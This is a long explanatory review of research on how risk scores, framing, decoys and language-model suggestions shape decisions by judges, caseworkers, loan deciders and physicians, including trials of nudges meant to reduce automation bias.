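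Some judges prefer to release more people than others, so the researchers held each judge's release rate fixed to make the comparison fair. For a judge who released 70 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had instead released the 70 percent with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from other judges' records, relying on the court's nearly random assignment of cases.

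On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of judges did worse than it and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than random choice. In a survey, the judges who beat the algorithm said they put more weight on information it didn't have, such as mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime.

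In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble. The two results are easier to reconcile given that a tool can rank people well by risk and still have a badly chosen cutoff for cash bail. Angelova and colleagues tested an algorithm's ranking, using the judge's own release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a complete recommendation, including the cutoff.

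Anyone who wants judges to defer less should first ask which part of the tool they defer to. If the cutoff is too harsh, the people who set it can move it, which would do more than urging each judge to resist. If the ranking is poor, judges need better information, not just more freedom. In the mid-Atlantic city, encouraging all judges to override more would mostly have encouraged the 90 percent who did so badly. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every decision-maker. A court could track how each judge's overrides turn out and give more discretion to those who do better than the tool.

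If Albright is right that judges follow recommendations because they fear blame, warning them that the software makes mistakes won't help much, since they may already know that. A court that wants judges to depart from bad recommendations has to defend them when they do so for good reasons and the defendant reoffends anyway. Removing the recommendation would not make the choice neutral. Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges had no recommendation, and they required money bail from a third of the people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors.

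## How showing a risk score changes the weight given to risk

In Kentucky, adding a recommendation to an existing score changed judges' decisions, but a score might also change decisions without a recommendation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) concluded from an online experiment with 2,140 people that seeing a score changes how much weight people give to risk, as well as their estimate of it. The experiment tested an assumption that supporters of risk scores usually make, that a score improves a judge's estimate of the danger but doesn't change how the judge weighs it against the defendant's liberty.

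### Predicting a risk and deciding what to do about it

Green and Chen split a judge's decision into two steps. The judge first predicts, for example, that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing court or being rearrested. The judge then decides whether that risk justifies jail, given how jail would affect the defendant's job, family and legal defense. Researchers can use court records to check whether a set of predictions was accurate, but not to determine whether a 30 percent risk is too high to accept.

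Suppose a judge who would have released a defendant orders jail after seeing a risk score. The score may have raised the judge's estimate of the risk from 30 to 50 percent, or the judge may still estimate 30 percent but give that risk more weight. Earlier experiments, including one with 340 judges, found that scores change sentencing decisions, but they couldn't separate these explanations because nobody knew how high the participants thought the risk was.

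Green and Chen had some participants estimate risk and others make decisions, and they showed a score to only some of the people in each group. Asking each participant for an estimate and then a decision could have hidden the effect they were looking for, because a question about risk draws attention to risk even among people who see no score.

About half of the participants considered whether to jail or release defendants before trial. The rest considered whether to approve government home-improvement loans, which are meant for people who can't get affordable credit from a bank. The researchers built the risk scores from real records of defendants and borrowers. Each score was a percentage, shown without a suggested decision. Green and Chen estimated the risk each decider had in mind by averaging other participants' estimates for the same defendant or applicant, using estimates made with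 a score if the decider had seen one and without a score otherwise.

They then fitted this equation to the decisions:

log-odds of refusal = a + b × risk + c × score + d × risk × score

"Refusal" means jail or a rejected loan, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of refusal divided by the chance of approval. Risk is measured in units of 10 percentage points, and "score" is 1 for people who saw one and 0 for everyone else. If a score changes only people's estimates, c and d should be zero, because people with the same estimate should be equally likely to refuse whether or not they saw a score. A positive c means that people who saw a score are more cautious at every level of risk, and a positive d means that each increase in risk has a larger effect on their decisions.

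Suppose two participants both think a loan applicant has a 30 percent chance of defaulting, but only one has seen a risk score. For the loans task, a was −4.15 and b was 0.60, so the log-odds of rejection for the participant without a score are −4.15 + 0.60 × 3 = −2.35, which is an 8.7 percent chance of rejecting the applicant. For the participant with a score, c adds 0.74 and d adds 0.05 × 3, which raises the log-odds to −1.46 and the chance of rejection to 18.8 percent. A participant without a score would have to put the risk of default at about 45 percent to be as likely to reject the applicant.

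The table gives the fitted chance of refusal at several levels of estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Jail, no score | Jail, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 24% | 46% |
| 70% | 81% | 90% | 51% | 75% |

In the loans task, people who saw a score were more cautious at every level of risk than people who didn't. In the jail task, they were more sensitive to differences in risk. They were more lenient than the other group when the estimated risk was below a little over 40 percent, and harsher above that.

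### What the 8.3 and 1.9 percent measure

Seeing the risk scores improved people's predictions. Average accuracy, measured as 1 minus the squared error so that 1 is perfect, rose from 0.72 to 0.75 in the jail task and from 0.75 to 0.83 in the loans task. These levels are modest, since answering "50 percent" every time would get 0.75.

In the loans task, the scores also lowered the average estimate of default risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. The rejection rate went from 22.1 to 23.1 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If participants had believed the lower estimates and kept their old standards, they would have approved many more loans.

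Green and Chen report that the change in the weight given to risk cut government aid by 8.3 percent. This figure is in percentage points and comes from a simulation of about 4,200 applicants. The simulated participants rejected 22.2 percent of applicants without scores and 23.2 percent with them, so showing scores reduced aid by only 1 point overall. If scores had changed only the estimates of risk and not the weight given to it, participants would have rejected 14.9 percent. The 8.3 points are the difference between this hypothetical rate and the 23.2 percent rejected with scores.

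The 1.9 percent for the jail task is also a simulated difference in percentage points. The detention rate was 5.6 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants if scores changed only the risk estimates, and 7.5 points higher if they also changed the weight given to risk. The new weight lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. The gap widened because greater sensitivity to risk mainly helps people with low estimates, and participants gave Black defendants higher estimates on average.

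Some of that difference may reflect policing. The scores predicted missed court dates and rearrests, and an arrest depends on the actions of the police as well as the defendant. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, analyzed data from COMPAS, a widely used US risk tool, and found that common prediction models made the racial bias in the data worse. If a score has this flaw, giving more weight to risk also increases the effect of that bias on decisions.

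### A change of policy without a debate

How much risk a government should accept is a policy question. Green and Chen argue that if risk scores made officials more cautious, the scores would change policy without anyone debating it. For example, a loan program for people whom banks turn down could start to apply standards closer to a bank's.

Officials might not notice the change in themselves. After the loans task, participants divided 100 points among the considerations that should guide such decisions. Those who had seen scores gave 39 points to the applicant's likelihood of repaying, and those who hadn't gave 41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agency that surveyed its staff about their priorities would probably not have detected the change.

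The argument depends on the risk that the deciders had in mind, which nobody observed. Only 15 percent of the borrowers in the loans task had defaulted, and people asked to estimate the risk without knowing this may guess far too high. Seeing scores would lead them to give lower estimates. But a participant who only has to say yes or no may never think of a number, so learning that the typical one is lower might not affect the decision. Green and Chen's method would count lower estimates with unchanged decisions as extra caution, even if the participant cared about risk as much as before.

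They consider whether scores influenced the estimators more than the deciders. They answer that almost half of the applicants whose estimated risk fell were rejected more often when participants saw a score, and that scores are unlikely to have pushed estimators and deciders in opposite directions. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because if scores had little effect on the decisions, chance alone would make rejections rise for about half of the applicants and fall for the other half.

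The jail result is less exposed to this problem, because the average estimate barely moved, from 40.6 to 38.9 percent. But it could also have another explanation. Without a score, participants may disagree widely about how risky a given defendant is. If a score brings their private estimates closer together, their decisions will follow the average estimate more closely even if nobody cares more about risk. Green and Chen discuss the similar idea that scores make people more confident in their estimates. They found no change in self-reported confidence, and they add that the effect on defendants would be the same either way. That is true, but the explanation still matters for the claim about policy, because officials who apply the same values more consistently haven't changed the policy in the way that officials with new values have.

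The participants were also US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rather than officials. They spent about 19 minutes on the experiment for a base payment of $3, and their answers didn't affect any real defendants or loan applicants. Green and Chen acknowledge that professionals may behave differently, though they cite evidence that judges and financial professionals share many of the biases found in laypeople. The experiment is a good reason to test a score before an agency adopts it, but it can't establish how large the effect would be in a court.

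### Did people neglect risk before?

Showing the score could be defensible even if all of these results are correct. If people gave too little weight to risk before they saw the score, the added weight corrects a mistake.

There is some evidence that judges neglect risk. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in courts, including a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail decisions. The judges in that study released defendants with a predicted 75 percent risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. They were especially likely to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor. By law, these judges had to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so greater sensitivity to risk would have brought their decisions closer to the legal standard.

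The defense fits Green and Chen's jail task fairly well. In the simulation, the change in weight lowered the share of defendants jailed unnecessarily from 27.4 to 24.2 percent. These defendants would have come to court and stayed out of trouble if released. The defense fits the loans task badly, because there the change raised the rejection rate for reliable borrowers from 11.5 to 18.1 percent in a program meant to accept more risk than a bank would.

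Whether people neglect risk depends on how much weight they should give it. Bail law gave the judges in Kleinberg's study a standard for this, but many decisions have no such standard, and in those cases people may deliberately depart from the score.

### Virginia judges and young defendants

Criminal sentencing is a decision of this kind, because judges consider blame as well as danger. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied a score that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud felonies. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a checked box on the front of the sentencing forms recommended an alternative punishment.

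Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, more than the 9 points for having been jailed or imprisoned five or more times as an adult. Young people do reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, on the view that young people are more impulsive and less to blame.

A judge who saw only the result might not realize that the points came from the defendant's age. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), only 29 percent of Virginia judges in one survey were "very familiar" with the tool they used. Judges who don't know the tool well could, according to the article, unintentionally punish defendants more harshly for being young.

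After Virginia adopted a risk score for sentencing, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Judges followed only 44 percent of the recommendations for an alternative punishment. They were also 6 to 7 points more likely to spare a defendant under 23 from incarceration than an older one with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines.

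In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret these departures as a sign that judges had other objectives. That complicates the defense based on neglect, because a judge who is lenient with a high-scoring 20-year-old may understand the risk and think something else matters more. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions. If so, studies like Kleinberg's may have mistaken some deliberately lenient decisions for prediction errors.

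Virginia's judges still responded to the tool. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The tool could only recommend leniency for these offenders, yet it did not reduce their overall rate of incarceration. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, perhaps because judges took the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a warning. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the tool's influence faded over the years.

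This resembles the jail task, where scores made people more lenient toward low risks and harsher toward high ones. As in Dane County, the opposite shifts canceled out in the totals, which is a reason for caution about Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The Virginia data can't show whether judges changed their estimates of risk or the weight they gave it, because no court recorded what they thought the risk was. Judges also received the score and the recommendation together.

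### Caseworkers who ignored the middle of the scale

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly selected some teams to see a score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. These teams discussed each case before looking at the score.

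The caseworkers found scores near the middle unhelpful. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant, and another called middling scores "useless." They paid more attention to very high and very low scores, mostly when these supported what they had already decided. When a score conflicted with their judgment, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. One team declined to investigate a case with a score of 19, arguing that the score didn't reflect the details of how the parents were caring for the child.

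They had some good reasons for this. The score came from past records and did not include the new report, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could score very low. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions. That is less surprising given that the tool predicted a removal within two years, while the caseworkers were judging whether a particular allegation needed investigating.

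The screen also showed the chance of removal for each score, but the caseworkers discussed only the number from 1 to 20. A score of 20 meant a 35 percent chance, so about two in three children with the highest possible score would stay at home. A caseworker who reacts to "20 out of 20" may treat removal as much more certain than a 35 percent chance.

The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, with scores of 16 and 20, the team had planned to take no further action but then chose to look into the report. Two cases prove little, but a larger trial in the same county, cited by Eiermann and colleagues, had a similar result. Caseworkers who could see scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. The authors suggest that caseworkers may have become more worried about missing a child in danger,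 which would be a change in weight like the one Green and Chen describe.

The transcripts are from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. The order of events probably mattered too, because these teams had reached a view before they saw the score, while Green and Chen's participants saw it along with the rest of the case.

Scores made more difference in another field experiment in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found that giving workers an algorithm reduced harm to children. Grimon and Mills attribute this to better estimates of risk, because workers who spend less time searching for data have more time to think and make fewer large mistakes. An agency could check whether its own score works this way by using Green and Chen's design, with some caseworkers estimating the risk in a sample of old cases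 and others deciding what to do about them.

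## How wording and unattractive alternatives change choices

A risk score gives the decision-maker new information, but wording or an extra option that hardly anyone wants can change a choice without adding any.

### The disease problem

The classic demonstration of a framing effect is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first program. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance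 that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first program.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by arguing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each additional life gained or lost counts a little less than the one before. For example, if value grew with the square root of the number of lives, saving 200 people would be worth 14.1 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 would be worth 24.5 ÷ 3 = 8.2, so people would prefer the certain option. If the starting point were that nobody had died, losing 400 people would count as −20 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 would count as −16.3, so people would prefer the gamble.

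People also tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, which psychologists call loss aversion. Loss aversion can't explain this reversal by itself, because it would make both options in the second version look worse by the same factor.

Wording has similar effects on answers to questions about medical treatment. *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* cites a review by Moxey and colleagues, which found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival rates as when they read death rates.

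### Decoys

A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one alternative but not clearly worse than another. Adding a decoy tends to shift people's choices toward the first alternative.

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that applies behavioral science to public policy, used a well-known example of a decoy in its 2025 trial, *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* An online magazine subscription costs $59, and a print subscription with online access costs $125. The decoy is a print subscription without online access, also for $125. Nobody has a good reason to choose it over the bundle, but it can make the bundle look like a bargain.

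A decoy changes choices by influencing the person looking at the list, while an extra option can change a computed ranking by stretching a scale. In an experiment that Bogard, Reiff and colleagues report in *Social inferences from choice context*, 72 percent of people chose a particular pair of binoculars from a list, and 84 percent did when the list also included a decoy inferior to that pair. The decoy also made people trust the seller less, and more of them said they would keep looking at other sellers.

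The decoy effect seems to be much smaller in ordinary shopping. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analyzed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain and found that decoys shifted preferences by roughly 1 percent. They also cite two replication efforts that found decoy effects only in artificial experiments that described the options with numbers. Decision-support tools often describe options this way, so the effect may be larger there than in shops. Software can delete a decoy before anyone sees it, but wording is harder to fix because a tool has to describe its options somehow.

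### Rhetorical misalignment

Chat assistants generate new wording for every answer. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "rhetorical misalignment" for cases where the way a model presents information leads people to make worse decisions than they could have made with the same information.

In the model, a physician decides whether to give a treatment that may work or fail. The baseline payoff is what the physician can expect using only what they already know. The rational payoff is what a perfect reasoner could expect after reading the AI's message, and the actual payoff is what the real physician gets after reading it. The AI's information is worth the rational payoff minus the baseline. The loss from presentation is the rational payoff minus the actual one.

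Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful treatment is worth 10, a failed one is worth -10, and not treating is worth 0. The physician should treat anyone with more than a 50 percent chance of success. The treatment works for 40 percent of patients, so a physician who knows nothing else treats nobody, for an average value of 0. Now an AI points to a blood test that divides patients into two equal groups, with success rates of 70 and 10 percent. Treating only the 70 percent group has an average value of 4 per treated patient, or 2 across all patients. If the AI's wording scares the physician out of treating anyone, the average falls back to 0 and the benefit of the information is lost.

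Wording could do this by changing what the physician believes. Cheng and colleagues represent this with a formula from the economist David Grether, which for two possible outcomes is:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is the test result's frequency among patients the treatment helps, divided by its frequency among the rest. In the example, the odds of success before the test are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and a good test result is 3.5 times as common among patients who benefit. A perfect reasoner, with α = β = 1, gets odds of 2.33, or a 70 percent chance of success. If bland wording makes the physician underreact to the evidence, so that β is 0.25, the physician gets odds of only 0.91, or a 48 percent chance, and doesn't treat.

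Wording could also change how the physician evaluates the outcomes. If the AI emphasizes the harm from a failed treatment, the physician might still put the chance of success at 70 percent but weigh the loss 2.5 times as heavily. The expected value of treating would then be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 25 = −0.5, so again the physician wouldn't treat.

Someone who saw only the decision couldn't tell which of these explanations was correct, a difficulty Green and Chen also faced with risk scores. The difference matters because a 48 percent estimate is a mistake, while greater concern about harm may be what the patient wants. Cheng and colleagues' framework counts both as losses because it judges decisions by the original payoffs.

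Their experiments don't measure these two effects separately. The researchers recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered a question from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. Each question had one correct answer, so there was little room for differences in values.

The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7 to 57.5 percent across 939 responses. But participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81 percent of cases. The rate was zero for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 2.4 percent for GPT-5.1 and 6.6 percent for a small model based on Llama 3.1.

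Some of these harmful changes followed an analysis that gave the wrong answer, so the content was at fault rather than the rhetoric. The cases where the AI's answer was right are more relevant. In those cases, participants who started with the right answer still abandoned it 5.6 percent of the time. One had the correct answer to a question about cervical cancer but switched after fixating on a phrase in the analysis about the "disruption of normal cell cycle regulation." The same point might have misled the participant however it was worded. Nobody read a neutral version of the same analysis, so the human experiment can't isolate the effect of style.

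The researchers also coded participants' explanations for signs of bias. The most common pattern, in 58.9 percent of coded cases, was deference to the AI as an expert. Deferring was often sensible, because the models were right in 65 percent of cases, while participants were right in fewer than half before they got help.

Cheng and colleagues used a simulation to isolate the effect of wording. They gave different language models the same pool of facts to present, then had another model read each result twice, once told to reason rationally and once told to show six common biases. The two readings produced different answers on about 1 percent of questions when GPT-5.1 or Gemini-2.5-Pro had written the text, and on 9 to 16 percent when one of the three smallest models had.

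This evidence is weaker than it seems. If every text had conveyed the same facts, a truly rational reader should have been equally accurate with all of them, but the "rational" reader's accuracy ranged from 75 to 94 percent. Either the smaller models lost or garbled some facts, or the wording influenced the rational reader too. The study defines the problem usefully and gives good reason to suspect that it exists, but measuring it convincingly would require showing people the same analysis in different words.

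### Wording also sways AI models

The wording of a choice can affect how a decision-support tool evaluates it. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, picks from a fixed list of options and assigns each a probability that other software can use. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* reports an experiment in which researchers gave Jev a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by about 34 percentage points. However, Jev selected the gamble in only 15 of 500 responses with the loss wording, up from none with the gain wording.

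A test that recorded only the selected option would have missed most of this effect. That matters if software acts on the probabilities, for example by handling a request automatically when one option scores at least 80 percent and sending it to a person otherwise. A developer could not correct for the effect by subtracting 34 points, because in a rewritten version of the problem, describing the outcomes as losses lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points.

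Wording can also change which option a model selects. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas while trying to keep the facts the same, and found that models changed their decisions 28.6 percent of the time on average. Plain paraphrases changed about 18 percent of decisions, so much of this was general instability. Retelling a scenario in terms of the values behind the option the model had rejected had the largest effect, reversing 36 to 47 percent of decisions. The main tests used small models, though they report similar patterns in larger ones. Simple remedies such as special instructions made the problem worse.

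A worried doctor who types a worried question could therefore get an answer that tilts the same way and take it as independent support.

### Can a chat assistant reduce these biases?

BIT's trial tested whether an assistant could help people see through a misleading presentation. In August 2025, BIT randomly assigned 3,793 adults in the UK and US to four groups. The first had no assistant. The second could choose to chat with an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but their assistant asked questions to encourage reflection and had instructions not to give answers.

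Besides the magazine offer, participants considered a club organizer who had paid either $300 or $30 toward a hotel room before finding a better room for free. Letting the money already spent affect that choice is called the sunk-cost fallacy. Participants also imagined being a taxi driver who took the more reliable of two routes to the airport. Some read that they arrived late anyway. Switching to the less reliable route because of this bad luck is outcome bias. The table shows how many percentage points each change in the scenario moved people's choices, calculated from BIT's regression results.

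| What moved people's choices | No assistant | Optional assistant | Required assistant | Reflective assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the decoy (away from the cheap subscription) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |
| Having paid more (toward the hotel) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Arriving late (toward the worse route) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |

The required assistant clearly reduced the sunk-cost fallacy and outcome bias. The smaller reductions with the optional and reflective assistants could have been due to chance. The required assistant also nearly eliminated anchoring on a random number. When participants guessed how many babies are born in the US each day, seeing 50,000 instead of 100 raised the median guess by about 24,000 without an assistant and about 2,000 with the required one. The optional assistant cut the effect by more than half, and the reflective one made no clear difference. This may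 be partly because an assistant that answers the question can supply a good estimate.

But requiring people to use the assistant made the decoy effect larger. When the decoy was absent, the assistant sometimes warned that the bundle was there to distort the user's judgment, which pushed people toward the cheap subscription. When the decoy was present, the assistant could correctly identify the trick and still recommend the bundle because it was better than the decoy. The group without an assistant did not show the usual decoy effect. Fewer of them chose the cheap subscription when the decoy was present, but no more chose the bundle, so some must have picked the decoy.

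The reflective assistant had its clearest effect on a moral question. Without an assistant, people were about 71 percentage points more likely to approve of diverting a train so that it kills one person instead of five than of pushing a man in front of it to save the five. The gap was 66 points with the optional assistant, 67 with the required one and 56 with the reflective one. BIT suggests that reflection made people more consistent. That is an improvement only if the two acts are morally alike, and many philosophers think they aren't.

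None of the assistants had a detectable effect on how participants later answered similar questions alone. The results also call for caution because dropout rates differed between groups. Ninety-four percent of participants without an assistant finished, compared with 83 percent with the optional assistant, 70 percent with the required one and 65 percent with the reflective one. BIT calculated that some effects could shrink substantially or reverse under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out.

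### Is there a neutral wording?

Cheng and colleagues needed neutral text for their simulation, and their edits show how hard it is to write. They changed a description of one sign from "pathognomonic" for a nerve disease to "characteristic" of it. Replacing the stronger word also weakened the medical claim, because a pathognomonic sign is enough to establish the diagnosis, while a characteristic one may also occur in other diseases.

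Even when two descriptions are strictly equivalent, neither is obviously the neutral one. Tversky and Kahneman compare framing to viewing two mountains. If the peak that looks taller changes with the vantage point, one impression must be wrong, and a surveyor can find out which. No such measurement can settle the disease problem. Someone who prefers the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other is inconsistent, but comparing the versions doesn't show which preference to give up.

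Wording can also convey information. Bogard and colleagues cite research suggesting that people treat the way someone presents a choice as a clue to that person's beliefs and intentions. A patient whose surgeon says that 90 of 100 people survive an operation may reasonably infer that the surgeon favors it. The patient may draw the same inference from a chat assistant's wording even when it reflects nobody's judgment of the case.

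One proposal is to show both descriptions side by side. Druckman (2001), in *Evaluating framing effects*, gave some people the disease problem in both formats and argued that their answers provide a baseline free of either frame's influence. This is attractive because the tool no longer has to describe outcomes only in terms of survival or only in terms of death.

But the evidence doesn't show that the combined version is neutral. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and death rates leaned toward surgery, as did those who saw only survival rates. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a review of earlier research, describes a similar result: a more toxic but more effective treatment appealed less to people who read a negative description than to people who read a positive or mixed one. The negative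 wording may have distorted choices while the positive wording didn't, or the positive half of the mixed description may have had more influence than the negative half. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what people prefer without any description, which no experiment can measure.

Showing both wordings is still a sensible default for a tool that reports survival rates, because it adds only one line and keeps the designer from leaving one out, but it doesn't remove the designer's influence. For important decisions, a tool could also ask for a choice under each wording, some time apart. If the answers differ, the patient and doctor know that the preference is unsettled and can talk about it. Druckman (2001), in *Using Credible Advice to Overcome Framing Effects*, argues that most experiments overstate framing effects because they make people decide without social contact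 or context.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people who remain torn ask "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" A patient can ask people who had the operation what life was like afterward. This won't always settle the matter, since the description someone adopts can affect how they experience the result. A patient who thinks of lasting pain as something they accepted in order to survive may bear it better than one who thinks of it only as a loss.

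## Doctors given wrong suggestions

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, either the wording or the content of the AI's analysis could have misled participants who dropped a right answer after reading it. In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested the effect of wrong content directly by planting errors in the AI suggestions shown to some of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. Those given the flawed suggestions still made worse diagnoses.

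### Three planted errors in six cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary medical references, a suggestion from ChatGPT-4o, or both. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases, while the other half got unmodified suggestions. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

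According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers who didn't know which suggestions a physician had seen gave points for each part.

| | Unmodified suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
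|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group's top diagnosis was right in only about 62 percent of the cases with errors, since 62 and 90.5 average about 76.

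The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but part of it may come from the lack of good advice. No group worked without AI, so the gap between Qazi's two groups combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. A physician who rejected a wrong suggestion and solved the case alone would still miss the help that the other group got from a right one. That help can be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, physicians scored 71.4 percent with a language model and 42.6 percent without one.

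The trial also doesn't show that the course was useless. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, points out that every participant had taken it, leaving no untrained group for comparison. Measuring its effect would require testing trained and untrained physicians, with and without planted errors. For example, if the errors lowered untrained physicians' scores by 28 points and trained physicians' scores by 14, the course would have halved the drop.

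Training may also help doctors benefit from good advice, but the evidence is indirect. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians did about equally well with GPT-4 (76 percent) and without it (74 percent), while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan gained far more from a model, but they also had far more room to improve, since their colleagues without one scored only 42.6 percent.

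### A traffic light for suspicious advice

In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues published a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It tested a behavioral nudge, a change in presentation meant to steer people without removing options. All 72 physicians had AI training and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions, which contained errors in three of six cases. A randomly chosen group also saw the nudge.

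The nudge included a line at the top of the screen giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which the researchers intended to anchor the doctor's expectations. Below it, each suggestion came with an accuracy rating and a colored light. According to the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the suggestion. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90 percent, ratings of 95, 90 and 70 would average 85 and produce a red light, while ratings of 99, 98 and 97 would produce an orange one.

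Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9), about half the 14-point drop that errors caused in the first trial. But the follow-up used a newer version of ChatGPT and had no group that received error-free suggestions, so it can't show how much of the errors' effect the nudge reversed. It also can't separate the effects of the nudge's two parts. The light probably mattered more, because ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case and doesn't help a doctor identify which three suggestions to distrust.

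It is unclear whether the light would catch a model's own mistakes. The researchers planted these errors, and a model may spot a planted error more easily than one it would have made itself. If ChatGPT-5.1 misreads a case, GPT-5.1 may misread it again when it rates the suggestion, and the other two models could misread a misleading case too. The doctor would then see a reassuring light next to a wrong diagnosis. A trial using errors that models made themselves would test this better.

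The light also needs a cutoff, as Kentucky's bail recommendation did. A hospital worried about missed cancers might want the light to turn red more often, but its doctors would then spend more time checking good suggestions.

Another possible remedy is to show doctors the model's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

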